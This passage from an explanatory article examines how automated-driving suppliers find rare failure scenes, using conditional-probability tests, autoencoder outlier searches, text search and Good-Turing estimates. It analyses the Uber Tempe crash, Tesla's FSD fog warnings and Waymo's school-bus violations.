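N is the number of training objects, L the number with less probable results, and E the number with equally probable ones. Adee and colleagues set the threshold at 5 percent, following earlier work. A result scores 1 if its whole range lies below 5 percent and 0 if the whole range lies above. If the range includes the threshold, the score is the fraction of the range below it. For missed objects that were largely hidden, the score is (5 − 1.6)/(9.6 − 1.6), or 0.42.

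The researchers add up the scores in each scene and flag the scene if the total exceeds 5 percent of the number of objects in it. In a scene with 20 objects, the limit is 1. Two missed cars in plain view score 2, so the experts examine the scene. Two missed cars behind a truck score less than 1 in total because the network already predicts such misses, so the scene is not flagged. With only five objects, the limit is 0.25, and a single hidden car would be enough to flag the scene.

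The scores for the whole table add up to about 500, or 5 percent of the objects. The threshold keeps the total near 5 percent whatever conditions the network contains. The test therefore shows whether surprising results bunch together in particular scenes, not how many failures the experts can explain. Bunching suggests that those scenes share a condition missing from the network. If the experts add the right condition, the surprises should spread out and fewer scenes should exceed the limit. But the number of scenes over the limit would also fall if the surprises bunched in even fewer scenes, so the experts should check which scenes have dropped out.

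### What the lidar data revealed

On average, the test flagged 3.68 percent of the test scenes. The experts examined the runs with the most flagged scenes. For missed objects, they examined 62 flagged scenes and could suggest a missing condition in 33. They classed the other 29 as acceptable chance occurrences, although some of these may also have a cause that the experts failed to recognise.

Traffic density and vehicle dimensions came up most often, 20 times each. Cars loaded on a trailer came up five times. Eight of the suggestions were labelling errors, faults in the reference data rather than the lidar software.

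The researchers then changed the network and repeated the test:

| Change to the network | Variable tested | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | Missed objects | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Add vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) | Missed objects | +29.0% | Rejected |
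| Add driving context (motorway or city) | Missed objects | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Remove truncation | Missed objects | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

Only 863 data points came from cities, compared with 199,645 from motorways, so the experts could not determine whether driving context matters. Elsewhere the paper reports around twenty thousand instances, so the true size of the dataset is unclear. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that traffic density may be a proxy for some unidentified third condition.

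They could not test "cars loaded on a trailer" because the data had no labels for it, and the network needs enough labelled examples to estimate a probability. A supplier could still add those scenes to its known-case database, since an entry requires only a recording in which the software failed.

The method assumes that the training data contain none of the rare scenes it is meant to find, but a random split of the data puts some of them in both parts. If an unlisted condition causes many misses in the training data, the network learns to predict misses there, and they no longer count as surprising. Adee and colleagues suggest repeating the random split many times, which helps only partly.

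The study also doesn't measure how many missing conditions the method fails to find. Researchers could test this by leaving out a condition that certainly matters, such as occlusion, and seeing whether experts who don't know it was left out can rediscover it from the flagged scenes.

### Porsche Engineering's search for outliers

Porsche Engineering's method needs neither labels nor a list of conditions. *Fast Forward* (Porsche Engineering Magazine, 2024) describes how the method uses a variational autoencoder to search test-drive videos and recordings of the signals that a car's control units exchange.

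An autoencoder is a neural network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses a recording through smaller and smaller layers into a short list of numbers called the latent vector. The decoder produces an approximate copy of the recording from those numbers. The vector is too short to hold everything, so training favours the features that matter most for rebuilding typical recordings.

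In the variational version, the encoder produces a mean and a standard deviation for each number instead of a single value. During training, the decoder receives a value drawn at random from the distribution they define. It therefore has to produce sensible output from any nearby point, which encourages similar recordings to end up close together.

Each recording then has a position in an abstract "latent space". Porsche Engineering's software maps how densely these positions are packed. Recordings of everyday driving cluster together, and the software treats isolated ones as possible corner cases. Some other detectors flag recordings that the decoder reconstructs poorly.

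Suppose the software counts the neighbours within a fixed distance of each recording. A drive behind an ordinary truck might have 5,000 neighbours and one behind a car transporter only three. If the software flags every recording with fewer than ten neighbours, engineers will see the one with the transporter. Raising the threshold to 100 would show them more rare scenes but also more ordinary ones. The magazine describes such thresholds as important but doesn't give the values Porsche Engineering uses.

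The article opens with a flat-bed truck carrying a car that faces backwards. The camera in a car cutting in behind the truck mistakes the truck's load for an oncoming vehicle, and the emergency braking system is about to intervene. The article calls this a classic corner case but doesn't claim that the autoencoder found it.

The other example seems to come from the project's own data. A lane-keeping function misidentified the edge of snow on the ground as a lane boundary, and the car made an uncomfortable sideways movement. Such cases go to the team responsible for the function as new test cases. Daniel Slieter of CARIAD, the Volkswagen Group's software company, said that developers can then adapt the function to make this error less likely.

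According to Porsche Engineering, the software analyses about 10,000 kilometres of driving in a few minutes and finds about five corner cases. The company says this saves "far more than 99 percent" of the working hours that a manual search would take. The saving is plausible, because 10,000 kilometres at an average of 80 km/h is 125 hours of video, while an engineer could review five clips in 50 minutes at ten minutes each.

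But picking five clips at random would save just as much time, so the saving doesn't show how well the search finds corner cases. The company has not published how many corner cases the search misses or how many of the clips it flags are useless. It is also unclear whether engineers narrowed a longer list down to these five. The claim is good evidence that the search is fast, but without error rates it is only weak evidence of thoroughness.

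A supplier with a database of known cases could estimate how well the search finds them by hiding 50 recordings of such cases among ordinary drives left out of the autoencoder's training data, then counting how many the search flags. If it flags 30, it finds about 60 percent of cases like those, though it may find a smaller share of the kinds that nobody has listed yet.

### What each method overlooks

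An outlier may pose no challenge to the car, as in Rahmani and colleagues' example of an unusual object far from the road. But the search may rank a corner case, such as their combination of high speed, low visibility and a sharp turn, as fairly ordinary because each part is common.

What counts as an outlier also depends on the recordings used for training. Porsche Engineering reports a particularly high number of corner cases in Sweden and Finland, partly because of snow. Snow is common for drivers there, so the results may partly reflect how those countries differ from the places where the company collected most of its data.

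The outlier search would probably miss the pedestrian in fog. The fog might make the recording unusual, but she wouldn't add much to that. She is about 45 pixels tall at 42 metres and barely differs from the background, so an autoencoder that keeps only the main features would probably give the foggy street the same position with or without her. A search of the car's internal signals would do no better, because she was never in the object list.

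The Bosch method could flag the pedestrian crossing in fog if somebody had labelled her. However, weather is already one of its conditions, so if the software often misses people in fog, the network predicts that it will miss her too, and the method may not flag her. This is acceptable when experts have already listed fog, but a scene the method doesn't flag isn't necessarily safe. The method is most useful where the outlier search is weakest, for example when the software misses a fully visible car on a clear day and nothing in the scene looks odd.

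The reversed car on the flat-bed truck is the opposite case. The camera detected an object but misjudged what it was doing, and Adee and colleagues tested only for missed objects. Their method could also cover wrong classes and positions, but the engineers would first have to define and label those errors. The outlier search doesn't need these definitions or labels, and it could flag the truck even if the current product handles it correctly, which would be useful for testing the next product.

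### Searching recordings by text

Once engineers have one recording of a car transporter, they need more. They can search for more by typing "car on a trailer" into a tool that uses a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text together. The model converts the words and every image into vectors in one shared space, and the search returns the images whose vectors are closest to the vector for the words.

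Measuring what such a search misses takes a lot of work, because somebody has to look at every image. For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) had annotators check 423,798 images from eleven driving datasets for 90 rare kinds of object and scene, including fog, car trailers and trucks carrying cars. This took more than a minute per image, or over 7,000 hours in total.

The researchers scored searches in two ways. R-precision is the share of relevant images among the top R results, where R is the total number of relevant images. Average precision is the average of the shares of relevant results down to each relevant image in the ranking. If three images show a car on a trailer and the search ranks them first, fourth and tenth, R-precision is 1/3, because only one of the top three results is relevant. Average precision is (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10)/3, or 60 percent.

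Text searches did better than searches with example images, and extra training on the rare classes improved the results significantly, but Embacher and colleagues still call the overall performance "unsatisfactory". Small objects may partly explain this, since half of those in the smallest category covered an area smaller than 28 by 28 pixels. A supplier can use such a search to collect more examples of a case, but the recordings may still contain examples even if the search finds none.

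Unlike most collections of corner cases, this one keeps every ordinary image, which matters because precision depends heavily on how rare the target is. Suppose a search finds 90 percent of foggy crossings and wrongly flags 1 percent of other clips. In a hand-picked set where one clip in ten shows a foggy crossing, about 91 percent of the flagged clips are correct. If only one clip in 100,000 shows one, a search of a million clips flags nine of the ten foggy crossings and about 10,000 other clips, so less than 0.1 percent of the flagged clips are correct.

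Many dangerous situations depend on movement, which a single image doesn't show. Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025), in *RefAV*, assembled 10,000 written descriptions of traffic situations to search for in 1,000 recorded drives, and found that off-the-shelf vision-language models performed poorly. *SMc2f* (2026) describes an alternative in which a language model turns the description into a short program that filters the recorded paths of road users. Such a program could find pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, but only those whose paths were recorded. If the paths come from the software under test, the program would not find the pedestrians that software missed.

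Text search also requires somebody to think of the query. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that avoids this. A language model extracts the elements of each scene from written annotations, and the software scores each element by how rare it is. People then check the highest-ranked scenes. This could find a car transporter that nobody had searched for, if the annotation mentioned the car on the truck.

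### Triggers in customers' cars

Test drives cover far less ground than customers do, but customers' cars cannot send home everything they record. Software in the car has to decide what to keep, using a condition that engineers call a trigger. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, classify triggers by whether they respond to a rule, to recognised content, to an error, or to a difference from data already collected. For the pedestrian in fog, an example of each would work like this:

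| Trigger | Does the car save the scene? |
|---|---|
| The driver brakes hard while the object list shows nothing ahead | Yes |
| The software recognises a pedestrian in fog | No, because it missed her |
| New software running in the background disagrees with the old | Only if the new software detects her |
| The scene differs from those already collected | Perhaps, because of the fog |

The braking rule is simple and would catch this case, but it would also save every scene where a driver braked for a pothole or a red light that was not in the object list. It would fail if the driver did not see her before the car detected her.

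Porsche Engineering already has tools for several of these approaches. Its article *The Big Loop* describes a 2021 trial in which software in a test car selected scenes where adaptive cruise control reacted badly to other cars cutting in. The article also explains how a new software version could run in the background on the same sensor data while the old one controlled the car. Porsche's *Data-driven development* (2025) reports that by late 2025 the company offered a data collector for series-production cars, which engineers can set remotely to record events such as the car's handling of an emergency.

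A third tool compares the car's road-sign readings with those of an independent detector, a smartphone on the windscreen running software from the Berlin start-up Peregrine.ai. If the readings differ, the phone photographs the sign and starts a recording of the vehicle's data. Porsche Engineering Magazine reports successful tests during the development of the new Porsche Macan, but does not give the share of differing readings in which the car was wrong. There are no published hit rates for the series-production collector either.

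A supplier would also need to check what data a trigger saves. The 2021 trial used the camera's interpreted signals, such as the distances to other vehicles, not its raw images. Those signals can show that a driver braked for something the car didn't report, but a replay test needs the raw images.

### When to stop looking

Engineers could keep searching forever, so they need some idea of how much they have yet to find. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It uses the number of types that have turned up exactly once:

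P(next event is of a new type) ≈ types seen once / events sampled

Suppose engineers sort 10,000 randomly sampled failures into types, and 40 of the types occur only once. If they removed one failure at random, the chance that none of the others shared its type would be 40 in 10,000, or 0.4 percent. The next failure they sample should behave much like the one they removed, so it has about a 0.4 percent chance of being of a new type.

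The figure is uncertain because it is based on only 40 events. If another 20 types had occurred exactly twice, the 95 percent confidence interval would be roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percent.

The estimate assumes that the events are independent, and that the next one comes from the same roads, weather and software as the sample. Counting five clips of the same snow edge from one afternoon as independent events would make the snow edge look like a familiar type and the estimate too low. A new sensor or a retrained network can cause new kinds of failure, so the count has to start again. If engineers find their events with an outlier search, the estimate covers only the kinds of scene the search can flag.

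It also assumes that people can recognise a type when they see one, which matters a lot for Adee and colleagues' list of suggested conditions for missed objects. The list has 90 mentions, and only one condition, a divider on the road, appears once, which gives an estimate of 1.1 percent. But the experts had no explanation for 29 further scenes. If each had its own unknown cause, the estimate would be 30/119, or 25 percent. Neither figure is reliable, partly because the experts often named several conditions in one scene.

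Even if the estimate of 0.4 percent is sound, it may not be low enough to stop looking for new types of corner case. At Porsche Engineering's rate of one corner case every 2,000 kilometres, a new type would turn up about every 500,000 kilometres. A million cars that each drove 30 kilometres a day would together meet such scenes about 60 times a day. Most might be harmless, but the estimate doesn't account for severity.

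Porsche Engineering suggests judging whether it has enough data by how closely new recordings resemble known corner cases. This has the same limitation as the Good-Turing estimate, because a dangerous detail that the autoencoder discards can't make a recording look new. Adee and colleagues consider stopping once few enough scenes are surprising, but accept that the network might still be incomplete.

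A supplier can reasonably stop using one search method when it rarely finds new types of cases and the latest ones are minor. It should then try a different method on the same recordings before concluding that they contain nothing else important.

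## Crashes and violations in conditions already known

A company can know that a condition is dangerous and still put a car on the road that handles it badly. Three public records from the United States, on Uber, Tesla and Waymo, help explain how. These companies develop or operate whole vehicles, so the records are not evidence about suppliers' databases. An accident also doesn't show whether or how often a company's engineers had tested the scene beforehand.

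A tested product can still fail in a known condition for three reasons. The database may not include the scene. The test's criterion may be so weak that a product can meet it and still be dangerous. The fog test would have this flaw if it accepted any detection of the woman, however late. Or the failure may be an accepted limitation, which means the company knows that the product can't handle the scene and releases it anyway, relying on a driver or on operating restrictions to prevent harm.

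Adding recordings to the database helps only if the scene was missing from it. If the pass criterion was too weak, the threshold has to be stricter. If the limitation was accepted, there has to be evidence that the driver or the operating restriction prevents harm.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at about 72 km/h on a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona. A woman pushing a bicycle was crossing about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car hit her at 63 km/h, and she died at the scene.

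The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's recorded data to reconstruct how its software had interpreted her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
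| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (by lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
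| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The radar first detected her when the car was about 110 metres away. Even with a one-second delay and Uber's limits on automatic braking, the car could have stopped in about 62 metres.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her class, it discarded her previous positions. Without them it could not calculate her movement, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept one class long enough to build up a new history, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or cyclist normally would, although she was walking across the road.

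The NTSB traced this to a design that "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could sometimes use a person's movement to predict that they would cross outside a crosswalk, but only while it consistently classified them as a pedestrian.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay made the crash worse, but probably not by much. If the car had braked immediately within Uber's limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 56 km/h, so the earlier errors mattered more.

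Uber had good reason to expect crossings like this, but its software design left them out. Its operators, who sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the car was driving itself. Their training included motorised dummies on a closed course, partly to teach them to look out for jaywalkers.

That omission is a missing requirement, which isn't quite the same as a missing entry in a database of test scenes. Uber's cars recorded video continuously and had driven this route about 50,000 times, so the company may well have had recordings of similar crossings. The NTSB's finding about the design doesn't establish whether engineers had turned any of those recordings into tests.

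By contrast, Uber knew that the car would not brake during the one-second pause and counted on the operator to do so. The operator was streaming a television show that night, according to her phone records. She looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors.

Replaying the sensor data through the perception software could have exposed the changing classes, but only with a suitable pass criterion. The software would probably have passed a test that required only an object in roughly the right place. It would have failed the criterion suggested for the fog scene, which also requires the right class and direction of movement. Neither criterion would have revealed the braking pause, which came after perception.

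After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the pause and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

This is reasonable evidence that the changes fixed the failure that prompted them, although it comes from Uber's own simulation. The company returned to public roads in December 2018 on a one-mile loop, at no more than 40 km/h. The NTSB's report therefore can't show whether the changes worked on public roads at the original speed.

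Volvo, which built the car, simulated what its emergency braking would have done in 20 versions of the scene, varying the woman's speed and angle. Uber had switched that braking off during automated driving. The simulated car avoided her in 17 versions and slowed to less than 16 km/h before hitting her in the other three. But Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the simulations are weak evidence of how reliably a real camera and radar would have detected her at night.

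### Tesla's warnings in glare and fog

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury.

By March 2026 the regulator had linked nine crashes to the problem, and the toll was still one death and one injury. NHTSA (2026) then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says that this step typically precedes a recall and that Tesla may have under-reported such crashes.

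The latest confirmed stage is the engineering analysis. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) for more evidence by 12 August. The defect was still an allegation when NHTSA made this request.

FSD has software that is supposed to detect when fog or other poor visibility has degraded its performance and to warn the driver. NHTSA alleges that this software does neither properly. According to the agency's March filing, warnings in the crashes it had reviewed came only immediately before the crash, if at all.

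These conditions were foreseeable. NHTSA calls them relatively common, and Tesla had already built an alert for them, called "FSD Degraded", into FSD. There is no public record of how thoroughly Tesla tested the alert. NHTSA asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in its training, validation and test data, and how far away the system can detect and classify objects in such conditions.

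According to the letter, Tesla often uses the word "regressions" as a performance measure in documents relevant to the warning system, and NHTSA asked how the company defines it. Tesla therefore seems to track whether performance gets worse, but the letter doesn't show which scenes Tesla uses or what counts as a pass.

If NHTSA is right, the failure lies partly in sensing and partly in the software's check on its own performance. A replay test could expose a late warning if someone had labelled the moment when visibility became too poor. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs 5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake will travel 139 metres in that time. A warning half a second before impact would come only 14 metres from the obstacle, but the system would still pass a test that checked only whether the warning appeared in the clip.

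Replaying a scene can't show whether the driver would respond to an alert. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A test that counted alerts would give the same score before and after that change, so only tests with drivers could measure its effect on their responses.

More sensitive detection can also produce more false warnings, and drivers may learn to ignore warnings if false ones are frequent. NHTSA asked Tesla for its counts of correct, false and missed detections, and about any trade-offs from changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking.

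In 2024, after a fatal crash the year before, Tesla began developing an update to improve the warnings. NHTSA said in its March filing that it did not know which cars had received the update. In the same filing, quoted by CleanTechnica (2026), the agency raised concerns about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated", so the update remains unproven.

Nine crashes also can't provide a failure rate without the distance driven in fog or glare. NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by weather, so even a complete answer would not include that distance.

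The public record doesn't show whether this is a weak criterion or an accepted limitation. Tesla may have believed the warnings came early enough, or it may have known that they sometimes didn't and relied on drivers to keep watching. NHTSA has asked for everything related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using only cameras. Radar loses little of its signal in fog, but the title alone doesn't show what Tesla knew.

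Relying on the driver works only if the driver knows about the limitation. NHTSA asked Tesla to justify public statements including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Musk made the claim in reply to a post that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children, with red lights flashing and stop arms extended. Many of the taxis first slowed or stopped, then drove on too soon. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a student was crossing the street during one incident in Austin, Texas.

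NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. By 24 November, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer completes.

Waymo's software already had a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour and no collisions.

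Stopped school buses are an obvious condition to plan for. The NTSB's Tempe report gives one as an example of an event that Uber's operators could flag for engineers. Waymo also designed its cars to stop for stopped school buses. According to Waymo, the problem appeared only with the August release, which makes it a regression.

In this account, the software failed at prediction and then at the driving decision, so a replay of perception alone would probably have missed the failure. Perception could correctly detect the bus, its flashing lights and its extended arm, and the car could still drive past. Engineers would need to run the complete driving software in simulation, with a bus that stays stopped while the car waits.

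Whether a test catches these violations also depends on its pass criterion. Many of these cars would have passed a test that ended when they stopped, or one that checked only for collisions. A better test would run until the bus turned off its lights and retracted its arm, and would fail any car that moved before then. Waymo's public explanation doesn't include its test criteria, and the violations alone don't show whether it had a weak test for this sequence or none.

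### Violations after Waymo's recall

Waymo installed the corrected software in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall. The Austin district reported five violations in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of the cars involved may still have had the old version.

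That can't explain the later violations. Waymo received at least four more between the update and late January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

The NTSB describes one such incident in detail in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the clear morning of 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out. This account is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

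To an onlooker, this incident looks much like the earlier ones, but the recalled fault doesn't explain it. The question suggests that the software was uncertain about the bus's signals, which is a perception problem, and a human then answered wrongly. Replaying perception alone might have revealed the uncertainty, but not the wrong answer. Engineers who filed both incidents under "passes stopped school bus" and tested only for the August fault would miss this failure.

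Waymo may have suspected a perception problem as well. It met the school district in December 2025 to discuss collecting data on different light patterns and conditions, according to Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

The school districts' counts also suggest that the violations had more than one cause. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 violations in Austin by late January and nine in Atlanta since May 2025, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the recalled behaviour. The districts' figures may include incidents that never led to a citation, but any violation before the August release must have had another cause.

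On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall was adequate. It said most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures, since Austin had counted 19 violations by late November 2025 and only four more by late January. Either many more followed, or NHTSA is counting a different set of incidents.

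The remedy did not stop the violations. The correction to the August fault may still have worked, if other faults caused the later incidents. NHTSA is investigating what caused them.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires someone to record and report the violation. Waymo also says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Testing that claim would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered and how many it passed.

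In November 2025, the Austin school district had asked Waymo for a simpler remedy, keeping its cars off the road while school buses were running, but Waymo refused. After violations continued despite the software update, driving during those hours meant accepting a known limitation, whatever its cause.
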